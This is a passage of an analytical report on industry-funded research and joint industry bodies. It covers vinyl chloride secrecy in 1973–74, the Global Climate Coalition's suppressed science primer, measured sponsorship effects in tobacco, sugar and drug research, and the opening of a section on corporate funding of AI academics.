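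Some of the American companies were uneasy about the silence. In May 1973 their representatives met to plan a presentation to NIOSH, and Union Carbide's R. N. Wheeler described the discussion in a memo. They noted that a March letter from the association could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information did not at least reach the government. The chairman, T. R. Torkelson of Dow, pressed David Duffield of ICI hard to get the Europeans' permission to release their data. These details come from Wheeler (1973), in *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects*.

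The companies also decided what to leave out of their presentation to NIOSH. They dropped a recommended limit of 50 ppm because officials tended to cut such limits by a factor of ten. They removed references to vinyl chloride as an aerosol propellant, a use that Wheeler thought was a problem only for "beauticians and can fillers". They also omitted a Dow study in which exposed workers had about twice as many cancers as the comparison group. The study was small enough that the difference could have been due to chance, but NIOSH was asking for this kind of evidence.

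The meeting took place in Rockville, Maryland, on 17 July. Rowe of Dow, Wheeler of Union Carbide, W. E. Rinehart of Ethyl and George Best of the association's staff represented the association, and Duffield spoke for the Europeans. Three days later, Best sent the sponsors his confidential notes with a covering letter (Best 1973, in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*). The notes make it possible to compare what the companies knew with what their delegates said.

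| Known to the companies | Said at the meeting, according to Best's notes |
|---|---|
| Rats developed tumours at doses down to 250 ppm | Duffield first said that the work had "produced some tumors", and gave the dose when a NIOSH scientist asked |
| The tumours included kidney and liver tumours | Nobody named the organs |
| Maltoni was running the experiments in Bologna | Nobody named him; the delegates spoke of a European group's project |
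| Exposed Dow workers had more cancers than the comparison group | Nobody mentioned the study; Duffield said that an examination of ICI's employees had found no sign of a hazard |

Duffield also cast doubt on Viola's experiments and said there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. When a NIOSH scientist asked about aerosols, Wheeler replied that they had used vinyl chloride only in small quantities, in paint and lacquer cans. He may have been speaking only of his own company's sales, but his May memo had mentioned beauticians. The NIOSH director, Marcus Key, called the meeting highly useful and thanked the industry for its initiative.

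Later accounts overstate how much was concealed at the meeting. Sass and colleagues write that the delegates avoided any mention of Maltoni's findings, and Soffritti and colleagues say that the evidence of cancer at 250 ppm did not come up. Best's notes contradict both accounts. The notes alone would not be conclusive, because he worked for the association and may have wanted proof that it had told the government. But Jones, writing for NIOSH, confirms that the association reported preliminary European results showing tumours in animals. NIOSH therefore probably knew from July 1973 of cancer in animals at half the legal limit, and there is no sign that it acted on this before January 1974.

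Leaving out the liver tumours probably did more harm. Angiosarcoma is so rare that two or three cases at one plant would stand out to anyone who looked. In *Vinyl Chloride and DDT* (1975), an exchange of letters in the journal *Science*, Albert Clark defended the omission on behalf of the association. He argued that the types of tumour had no special significance because there were no known human cases. This is circular, because officials who did not know the type of tumour had little chance of finding the human cases. His better argument was that Maltoni had shown a table of early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, with a senior scientist from the US National Cancer Institute present, and that this scientist also thought the work needed further review.

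Clark was replying to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had accused his association of apparently deceiving NIOSH on purpose. The biochemist John Edsall, who wrote the committee's report, conceded some errors but maintained the main point. He believed the companies had seen extremely ominous results in animals but had felt no real alarm until workers died.

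### How the agreement helped and silenced its members

The agreement helped members of the group learn faster. Two days after hearing the Bologna results, the association signed a contract for its own animal study, with 50 ppm as the lowest dose. It had already decided to survey the causes of death among workers. Without the exchange, the Americans might have spent another year repeating tests at high doses.

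Every company that received the data gave up the right to pass it on, so an American producer that wanted to warn the government first needed permission from its European competitors. If it spoke without permission, it would break its promise and could expect to receive no more data from Bologna. The most cautious European sponsor could therefore silence twenty American companies, even though some of them wanted to speak. The association asked for consent in April, got it in June and briefed NIOSH in July, 168 days after its members had heard of the liver tumours.

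By contrast, the contract for the association's own animal study required publication. On 9 April 1974 the laboratory reported by telephone that mice had developed angiosarcoma at 50 ppm. The association told three government agencies the next day and the press within a week, although these results were preliminary too. The comparison is imperfect because workers' deaths were in the news by then and silence would have looked much worse. But a promise to publish, made before anyone knows the results, removes the need to ask each sponsor for consent afterwards. It is worth looking for in any such agreement, including the one between the AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum.

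### Goodrich's disclosure and the new limit

The secret came out because the pledge covered the Europeans' results but left Goodrich free to report its own employees' deaths. Workers from Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, died of angiosarcoma in September 1971, March 1973 and December 1973, and the plant physician, John Creech, noticed the pattern. Goodrich told NIOSH about the deaths on 22 January 1974 and announced them publicly the next day. One of its doctors had been at the association's meeting in November when Duffield's group confirmed the malignant tumours in rats, and Soffritti and colleagues think that Maltoni's data influenced the decision to disclose.

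The government then moved quickly. Maltoni testified on 15 February at a hearing of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace exposure limits, and on 5 April OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. By May the count of deaths from angiosarcoma had reached 13. In October OSHA announced a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over the working day, with up to 5 ppm allowed for short periods. Earlier disclosure could have reduced the exposure of everyone still working in the plants, though it would probably not have saved the men who died in these years, because the cancer takes many years to develop.

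A second trade association, the Society of the Plastics Industry, had about 1,500 members, and its full members and their customers had much to lose if PVC became scarce. It claimed that none of its members could operate under the standard NIOSH had proposed, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*. Industry estimates of the damage ran as high as $90 billion and 2 million jobs. An analysis in 2000, which Soffritti and colleagues cite, put the actual cost of compliance at $278 million, less than a three-hundredth of the highest estimate. Nearly all US plants met the limit in under two years, mainly by containing the gas better and monitoring exposure, and sales continued to grow.

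The two sums may not measure the same thing. A loss of $90 billion makes sense only if plants closed and their customers ran out of plastic, whereas $278 million is what companies spent to stay open. The forecast was therefore wrong mainly about whether companies could comply at all. Some of this pessimism was sincere, since Union Carbide had said in the private discussion of May 1973, with no regulators present, that no resin plant could operate at 5 ppm.

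In court, however, the manufacturers claimed only that producers of the gas could not go below an average of 2 to 5 ppm, and that PVC makers would struggle below 10 to 15. The appeal judges upheld the 1 ppm limit in January 1975 and told the companies to have more faith in their own technology. Environmental Law Reporter supported strict protection but complained that the court had hardly examined whether the limit was feasible. The complaint was reasonable at the time, even though the companies did manage to comply. Companies are poorly placed to estimate the cost of a remedy they haven't tried, but outsiders seldom have a better estimate. OSHA had said that nobody could yet judge feasibility objectively, because the industry had not introduced all the controls already available.

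### The dispute over *Deceit and Denial*

The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner made much of this history widely known in *Deceit and Denial* (2002). They argue that the companies deliberately hid the danger from workers, the public and the government. Markowitz told PBS that the industry wanted to keep the story quiet for as long as possible. *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2009) explains that the book drew on documents that emerged through lawsuits. Both men have testified in cases against industry.

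In one such case, a former chemical worker in Mississippi with liver cancer sued Airco and other companies. Markowitz was an expert witness for the worker. The companies retained Philip Scranton, a historian at Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique of the book and of Markowitz's testimony. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, the judge heard that the research was "not valid" and that someone had "subverted" the publisher's review process. Scranton also accused Markowitz of having "frequently and flagrantly violated" the standards of his profession.

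The authors replied on the History News Network that the industry had bought Scranton's name and effort. They also objected that the industry's lawyers had subpoenaed five of the eight scholars who had reviewed the manuscript, as well as the University of California Press and the foundation that supported the research, and called this an unprecedented interference with academic review. But one of the reviewers, David Kotelchuck, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that it was "perfectly reasonable" for the companies to question people who knew about the evidence, though he also thought the book scientifically sound. *Reducing toxic risks*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called the history carefully documented.

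Each historian was working for a party to the lawsuit, so their credentials cannot settle the dispute. The public documents are a better test. They support the book on the pledge, the months of silence and the material cut from the presentation. They fit less well with the idea that every company wanted secrecy, since Dow's representative was pressing for release in May 1973. Soffritti and colleagues also cite the book for the claim about 250 ppm, which Best's notes contradict. Correcting that claim does not clear the association, but the charge becomes that it disclosed too little too late, rather than nothing at all.

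### The five questions

1. Who paid? American companies paid for the US studies through their association. Maltoni's project cost more than $2 million over ten years, and most of this came from public institutions. The European companies nevertheless controlled the release of his early results to the Americans.

2. Who chose what was studied? The American sponsors settled their own doses after seeing the European results. They invited NIOSH to comment on the plan more than five months after signing the contract.

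3. Who could block publication? The European sponsors could stop the Americans from passing on the Bologna data, while the American studies had to be made public by contract. Such protection did not always last. In 1991 a study that the association had sponsored, under its later name of Chemical Manufacturers Association, reported an excess of brain cancer among workers. Two of its four authors retracted the finding two years later. Sass and colleagues quote a newspaper report that the sponsors had spent months trying to persuade the lead author to recant, though he denied that anyone had pressured him.

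4. Who could see the raw data? A named group of company representatives received the European findings, and Duffield's colleague at ICI once insisted that they clear all note paper from the tables before he would discuss them. The association described the terms of the exchange to the press in 1974, but historians obtained the companies' private notes and memos only through later lawsuits.

5. What happened to a member that failed or broke ranks? The association enforced no exposure limit on its members, although the same industry later created a safety programme with codes of practice. A company that broke the pledge risked its access to further data and its standing with the others. The outside backstop was OSHA, which imposed its emergency limit 73 days after Goodrich reported the deaths.

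## The Global Climate Coalition and its own scientists' advice, 1989 to 2002

The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade association, set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 to oppose compulsory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A year earlier, the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress had alarmed industry, and governments had founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A recent treaty had also forced chemical companies to cut substances that damage the ozone layer. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history of the coalition, its founders wanted to avoid a similar treaty on carbon.

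The Global Climate Coalition kept private its own advisers' opinion of climate science, which was less sceptical than the coalition's public position. The makers of vinyl chloride had withheld experimental results, but the coalition had no such results of its own, because climate scientists published theirs.

### How the coalition spoke for its members

The coalition began with 16 member organisations and had 79 by June 1991. Over its life, electric utilities made up about 22 per cent of the membership, coal, steel and rail interests another 22, oil and gas 15, and chemicals and transport 12 each. These shares understate the role of oil, because the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, was a member from the beginning, and William O'Keefe of the institute later ran the coalition. Brulle cautions that nobody outside the coalition knows how its members divided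 power.

The coalition separated from its parent in October 1991, because only recognised non-profit organisations could attend the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Its spokesmen made much the same three arguments to Congress and to negotiators for a decade: the science was uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to act too. At Rio the coalition demanded that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Developing countries would never have agreed to this, and Brulle thinks the coalition made the demand to rule out binding limits. The treaty contained no binding limits, and the coalition urged the Senate to approve it.

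The coalition's member companies also sent people to later talks through other organisations. At Geneva in July 1996, 28 people registered under the coalition's name and 17 more from its member companies registered with eight other organisations, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report by campaign researchers. From their badges, these 45 people would have appeared to represent nine separate groups.

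### The primer of December 1995

In December 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. That same month, the coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee had a draft of *Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer*. The committee's members worked for member companies and trade associations. Leonard Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, drafted the primer with help from John Kinsman of the utilities' trade association. Bernstein co-chaired the committee with Porter Womeldorff of Illinois Power, a utility that relied heavily on coal.

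Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, "is well established and cannot be denied". Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, an archive page, quotes this sentence and describes the rest of his draft. Bernstein set out the remaining uncertainties and assessed what he called contrarian theories, which challenged the standard account of warming. He thought they raised interesting questions but did "not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model". He found the work of Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, two scientists the coalition liked to cite, "not convincing".

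The committee then removed the last five pages, which contained the critique of the contrarian theories. Climate Files says members also removed language acknowledging where scientists agreed. Powerbase's *Global Climate Coalition*, a wiki entry based on press reports, cites the minutes of a committee meeting as evidence that the coalition knowingly left out sections that went against its agenda. Climate Files implies that the coalition then published the shortened primer.

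Also in December 1995, the coalition said in its bulletin that "no credible scientific evidence exists" to show that human activity had caused the warming so far. Climate Files' *1995 GCC Year-End Climate Watch Bulletin Vol. 3 Issue 5* notes that the same issue cited both Michaels and Lindzen. The coalition's public position later softened, though not steadily. The Global Climate Coalition's *Climate Models* (February 1997) still described climate science as "in its infancy", implying, as the tobacco companies had, that action should wait for more research.

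| Date | What the coalition told the public |
|---|---|
| 1994 | No evidence links a warming trend to human emissions, and burning less fossil fuel might even strengthen the greenhouse effect |
| December 1995 | The warming so far is within the range of natural variability |
| 1996 | Climate change is part of a natural warming trend |
| February 1997 | Climate models are "imperfect at best" |
| 1998 | Greenhouse gases could contribute to warming, but scientists disagree about its rate and magnitude |

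The primer became widely known on 24 April 2009, when Andrew Revkin covered it on the front page of The New York Times under the headline "Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate". His main example of double-dealing was a public backgrounder in which the coalition kept disputing science that its advisers had accepted. Eight days later the newspaper admitted that he had missed a revised version, which is the source of the table's last row. The coalition had distributed that version in 1998, and some form of it existed as early as 1995. Revkin told SEJournal that he could think of no bigger mistake in his career. But the revised backgrounder also omitted the advisers' opinion of the contrarian theories, and he maintained that this part of the story stood.

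Some later summaries also overstate the primer. Brulle writes that it showed human-driven climate change to be an established fact. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a US campaign group, describes it as an unequivocal warning that the companies' products were changing the climate. But Bernstein's best-known sentence is about the *potential* impact of emissions. A scientist could agree with it in 1995 and still doubt that a human influence had yet been detected in the temperature record. The committee took that position in its approved text, which the Climate Investigations Center quotes as stating that claims of a significant human impact to date "seem unsubstantiated".

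The coalition's use of contrarian scientists is harder to defend. The December bulletin may have gone to press before its editors saw the draft, but the Climate Investigations Center found that the coalition still relied on the same small group of scientists into the early 2000s. The coalition's readers could not have known that the joint chairman of its own science committee had examined the arguments of two of these scientists and was unconvinced.

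In 1996 the coalition sent journalists a memo that accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" because of late edits to the chapter behind the "discernible" influence finding, whose lead author was Ben Santer. *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes a major, organised attempt to discredit the report. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and governments endorsed the report in July. When the US State Department asked the coalition for its views that year, the science committee supplied a paper that questioned Santer's integrity. The committee had been much more candid in the draft it wrote for the coalition's own members.

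### Why members left, and what it changed

BP left first, in October 1996 according to Brulle. It said the time to consider climate policy was when "the possibility cannot be discounted" that greenhouse gases were linked to climate change, rather than when the link was conclusively proven. By 2000 nine corporations had left: five oil companies, two carmakers, a chemical manufacturer and a utility. Shell, one of the founders, also left. Ford left in 1999 and wrote two years later that it had once questioned the science and then "started listening". The coalition blamed Ford's decision on "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups".

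Other members were privately uneasy. After BP's exit, staff at the Association of International Automobile Manufacturers complained in an internal document that the coalition was claiming global warming had no scientific basis. They considered joining a different coalition, and their association had apparently left the Global Climate Coalition by late 1998.

Bernstein thought his effort from the inside had failed. *A Great Example of How the Media Twists Facts on Climate*, a post on the climate-sceptical Coyote Blog, reprinted a 2014 email in which he recalled "unsuccessfully trying to get them to recognize scientific reality". He credited environmental groups with putting the coalition out of business. His five pages stayed out of the newspapers for more than thirteen years, whereas BP left openly and publicly gave its reason. After BP left, the coalition could no longer plausibly claim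 to speak for every large oil company, and the remaining members had to defend their choice to stay. Shareholders filed resolutions on the subject, and the campaign group Ozone Action pressed companies to leave.

Members' departures did less to change the coalition's own statements. When worried members quit, those who remain have even less reason to revise the text. The milder backgrounder of 1998 may have had nothing to do with the departures, although it looks like a response to them, because some version of it existed by 1995.

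The strength of an exit as evidence of a change of mind also depends on its timing. BP left while compulsory limits were a real possibility, and so gave up its part in a fight that mattered to its business. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for strict conditions on any climate treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, did not meet them because it exempted developing countries. A coalition official told Brulle that many US firms then concluded the Senate would never ratify the treaty, and "turned their attention elsewhere". A company that resigned in 1999 or 2000 gave up little and improved its reputation. Ford may well have been sincere, but its exit is weaker evidence than BP's.

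Companies could also leave one joint body and stay in another. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists BP and Shell as members of the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, when the institute drafted a plan to secretly support researchers who would dispute climate science. BP had left the coalition, but its dues still supported an association with a similar message. In March 2000 the coalition restricted membership to trade associations, so no company had to appear on its list.

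The coalition stopped work in the summer of 2001, after President George W. Bush had withdrawn from Kyoto, and announced its closure on 29 January 2002. By then it had got what it wanted from the US government. Members' departures cost it money and weakened its standing, but did not defeat it.

### Cost, doubt and influence

Much of the coalition's case was about cost, and nothing in the primer contradicted this. The first study it commissioned, in July 1989, forecast that cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2000 would raise power prices by 20 per cent for industry and 15 per cent for households. In 1998 it circulated an estimate that Kyoto would cost a family of four $2,700. Another study it sponsored put the economic damage at up to $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. Nobody can check these figures against events, as people later could with the vinyl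 chloride makers' forecasts, because the United States never adopted the limits. The studies were still one-sided. Paul Bernstein (an economist, not the Mobil scientist), who worked on several of them, has said that they deliberately neglected the cost of failing to act.

The science was also uncertain in 1995. The IPCC worded its conclusion cautiously, and scientists still disagreed about how fast and how far the climate would warm. In his email, Leonard Bernstein called some of Exxon's doubts legitimate. The coalition was entitled to publicise such doubts, but uncertainty justifies delay only if waiting does little harm. BP looked at much the same evidence and decided it was time to discuss policy.

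Some evidence supports Brulle's view that the coalition played an important part in obstructing climate policy. O'Keefe said that the coalition met members of Congress every week before the 1997 Senate vote, and the resolution echoed its arguments about cost and developing countries. In talking points drafted for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, State Department officials wrote that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you".

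That was a courtesy to guests, however, and the Senate's vote of 95 to 0 suggests that many senators needed little persuading. The coalition had also lost some fights, including in Berlin in 1995, when governments agreed to negotiate binding targets. It recorded spending of $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001. In September 1997 it joined other trade associations in setting up a separate advertising campaign against Kyoto, which cost $13 million. Brulle himself names think tanks, individual companies and rival coalitions among the other influences. The coalition seems to have helped keep US policy voluntary, but it isn't clear that policy would have been different without it.

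### The five questions

1. Who paid? The members did, through dues that depended on a company's size and on whether it sat on the board. In 1994 these ran from $2,500 to $10,000. Annual spending fell from over $2 million in 1997 to about $550,000 in 2001.

2. Who chose what was studied? The members' own staff. Womeldorff drew up a list of topics on which the science was uncertain, such as climate models, sea level and the sun's variability, and the coalition concentrated on them for the next five years. It did little research of its own. From 1994 to 1996, 30 per cent of its committees' spending went on following the IPCC.

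3. Who could block publication? The science committee could cut its own chairman's text, and did. The coalition also paid the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank, for a paper on climate and health, and obtained editorial discretion over the final copy. In 1997 the think tank published a report on that subject without disclosing any industry funding. It was probably the same work, though the surviving documents do not prove it.

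4. Who could see the raw data? Anyone who followed the scientific literature could, which is why Bolin and other scientists were able to answer the attack on Santer within months. The advisers' private judgement emerged only because two lawsuits involving car dealers forced the release of documents.

5. What happened to a member that failed or broke ranks? The coalition set no standard that a member could fail. Ford got a public rebuke when it left, and there is no record of anything worse. No outside backstop policed what the coalition told the public. The IPCC could defend its own report, but it had no power over a lobby group that misdescribed it.

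## How far industry funding shifts research findings

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a joint body of the US sugar industry, sponsored its first project on heart disease. It paid nutrition scientists at Harvard University to review the published evidence on diet and the heart. In their review, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, they blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the Foundation's funding.

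Company documents from the tobacco, vinyl chloride and climate cases show what industries wanted from research, but they seldom show how much industry money changed scientists' conclusions. This is why historians still disagree about the sugar review. Other researchers have sorted large numbers of studies by who paid for them and compared the conclusions. They are trying to measure the sponsorship effect, the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder.

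### The sugar review and its critics

In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) used the Foundation's internal documents to show that the Foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for it and received drafts. They also argued that the Harvard reviewers, McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, applied a double standard when they criticised the studies that linked sugar to heart disease.

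Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, found no evidence of one. Their case depends on the order of events, as described in CUNY SPH's press release about the article, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). Hegsted's group had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry. To the industry's dismay, the study found that saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol, while sugar had little effect. The sugar industry later learned of these results and paid the researchers to review the literature and develop their theories. The American Heart Association had already told Americans to limit saturated fat, and there was much less evidence against sugar. Food companies were funding scientists on both sides, and authors did not yet have to disclose such support.

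The two sides continued the argument in the letters pages of *Science*. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied that Hegsted's willingness to displease the dairy industry had no bearing on whether he treated sugar fairly. They also denied concluding that the review changed dietary policy. The historians pointed to interviews in which members of the group had said something close to that, including a claim that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The historians' more important objection was that nobody had shown that the review would have been different without the sugar money.

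That objection is sound, but it excuses the scientists more than the Foundation. A sponsor that finds authors who already agree with it doesn't need to pressure them. The Foundation could expect Hegsted's group to blame fat because the group's own data pointed that way, and the Foundation's money helped turn that opinion into a review in a leading journal. Everyone at Harvard may have been sincere, but readers did not know that the sugar industry had set the review's objective and seen the drafts, information they would have wanted.

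According to *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025), the industry had quietly funded Stare since 1944, along with Ancel Keys, another leading advocate of the theory that fat causes heart disease. If so, sugar money reached Harvard long before the dairy-funded study. But the early Harvard project that the paper names was about tooth decay, so its funding is weak evidence that the industry influenced anyone's views on heart disease.

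### Comparisons of many studies

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published a comparison of 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 39 of the reviews found passive smoking harmless. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. The 29 made up 94 per cent of the reviews by such authors, which implies 31 in all. Of the other 75 reviews, 10 found passive smoking harmless, or about 13 per cent.

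| Authors | Found no harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds that an author with industry ties found no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For other authors they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. Dividing the first by the second gives a crude odds ratio of about 94. Authors with ties were seven times as likely to find no harm, not 94 times, since they did so in 94 per cent of their reviews and the others did so in 13 per cent. An odds ratio becomes very large when one group is almost unanimous, and this one depends heavily on the two reviews by authors with ties that found harm. If two more of the 31 had found harm, the ratio would have been 44. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the crude ratio runs from about 19 to about 460.

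The crude ratio also doesn't account for other differences between the two sets of reviews. Authors with ties might have written more often in the early 1980s, when the evidence was thinner, or in symposium proceedings without peer review. Either difference could explain part of the gap. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a regression that compares reviews of similar date, quality and type, so it will differ from 94 even though the counts are the same. Adjustment can't rule out every alternative explanation, however. If tobacco companies sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, their opinions would have led to the ties.

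Barnes and Bero also noted that very few of the 106 reviews were systematic. A systematic review searches for the evidence and weighs it by a stated method, which leaves less room for the author's preferences. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) used a similar design for artificially sweetened drinks. Authors with a financial conflict of interest reached conclusions favourable to the drinks in 18 of 22 reviews, and authors without one did so in 1 of 9. The original article misprinted the second count as 4 of 9, and *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) fixed it. Authors with a conflict were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, though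 with so few reviews the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 47. Every review funded by a competing industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, so industry-funded reviewers seem to reach conclusions that suit their particular funder, rather than simply being more lenient.

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pools the results of 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies with others. Those papers examined more than 8,000 trials in total, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). Each ratio below is the rate among industry-funded studies divided by the rate among the rest.

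| Measure | Ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

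If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials do. Cochrane grades the evidence for this as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The harms row is the most relevant to safety, but it is also the least certain. Its interval ranges from industry-funded studies reporting reassuring results on harms a third less often than other studies to reporting them almost three times as often.

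Company trials did better than other trials at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment, and Cochrane found no difference in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. A reviewer who checks a company's trial against a standard list of faults will therefore usually miss whatever shifts the findings.

Later trials fit the pattern, though the evidence is limited. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably high because doctors tend to cite successful treatments. The comparison also includes no trials without company money. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available.

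Studies have not found this effect consistently in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of general and abdominal surgery, counts 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found an association between industry funding and positive outcomes, and six did not. Most used samples from arbitrarily chosen journals or similar sources. Only two were based on a systematic search for trials, and neither found an association. Small samples may have hidden a real difference, but these results are a reason not to apply Cochrane's average to every field.

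The gap was far wider in reviews of passive smoking and sweetened drinks than in drug trials. One plausible reason is that researchers running a trial must follow a protocol and use a set of measurements, whereas reviewers decide which studies to trust and how to summarize them. Tobacco is also an extreme case, so the comparison is rough. The comparison is still relevant to joint industry bodies, because their shared statements about risk are much more like reviews than trials. Signatories select and interpret evidence, usually without a stated method.

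### How results shift without fraud

A funder can shape a whole field by choosing which questions to pay for, as the Council for Tobacco Research did when it funded work on possible causes of cancer other than smoking. Funding can also shift findings after the question is chosen, through decisions that each look reasonable.

The choice of what to compare a product with can change how good it looks. Suppose a new drug cures 60 per cent of patients, while an older rival cures 65 per cent at full dose and 50 per cent at half dose. The new drug will look worse in a trial against the full dose and better in a trial against the half dose, though both trials report true figures. AI developers have a similar choice when they publish test scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that companies have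 sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Their example comes from tests of general ability, but they warn that the same could happen in safety.

Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. If a product has no effect and they test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Reporting only that outcome would be misconduct. But a sponsor can legitimately decide before the trial, without hiding anything, to measure an outcome on which its product is likely to do well, such as blood pressure instead of deaths.

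Authors have even more freedom when they interpret results. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* compares opinion pieces about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Of the 80 pieces that had industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest, 67 were positive about the drug's role, compared with 55 of the other 141. These writers could all read the same trials. Some may have taken company money because they already thought well of the drug. But Cochrane's finding about agreement between results and conclusions also suggests that funding affects interpretation, because it compares each study's conclusions with its own data.

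A right to publish, which the tobacco council's ordinary grantees seem to have had, may not solve this problem. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a review funded by the tobacco industry and argues that the industry works to get favourable messages published and circulated whatever rights authors keep. The altered conclusions could do the most harm to parents and doctors.

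A sponsor's last chance to affect the record is in choosing which trials to publish. For example, a company and a group of universities might each run ten trials of the same product and get three favourable results. The universities publish all ten trials, while the company publishes its three favourable ones and two of the others. Readers then see a success rate of 30 per cent from the universities and 60 per cent from the company, although every published trial is accurate.

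Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, traced the Sugar Research Foundation's support for animal experiments on sugar. They later wrote that the Foundation ended the funding and did not disclose preliminary data that strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Funders end grants for many ordinary reasons, but this episode counts more heavily against the Foundation than the 1967 review does, because outside scientists never saw the data and could not debate them.

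Some of the measured effect may not be bias. Large trials are expensive, so a company tends to pay for one when earlier tests suggest its product works. A public funder may test a treatment it suspects is useless. Company trials would then succeed more often even if everyone designed, interpreted and published trials in the same way.

### Judging a single study

Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 gives a rough guide to how much suspicion industry funding deserves. If funding causes the whole difference, an assumption unfavourable to sponsors, industry funding produces 127 favourable trials for every 100 that independent funding would have produced. The funding then accounts for 27 of the 127, or 21 per cent. A reader who dismissed a favourable drug trial because a company had paid for it would be wrong about the effect of the money roughly four times in five.

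The same calculation gives a very different result for passive smoking. If authors with tobacco ties had found no harm as often as other authors did, they would have done so in about four of their 31 reviews. They did so in 29, an excess of about 25, or 86 per cent of the 29. Strong suspicion of those 29 reviews is reasonable, but we cannot tell from these counts which four would have found no harm anyway, and some of the excess may reflect the industry's choice of authors who were already sceptical.

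To show that funding biased a particular study, a critic needs evidence about that study, such as an earlier draft, a protocol that names a different outcome, the raw data or letters from the sponsor. Kearns and colleagues have some such evidence for the sugar review, but not a draft that changed direction after the Foundation read it. Hegsted's dairy-funded work is evidence against bias, because it shows he would publish a result his sponsor disliked. Funders can try to prevent bias, as the US government and carmakers did when they set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution.

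### Corporate money and AI research

The best-known count of AI academics who have received corporate money, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the web pages and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to see whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or the social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, before Anthropic was founded.

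| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52 per cent |
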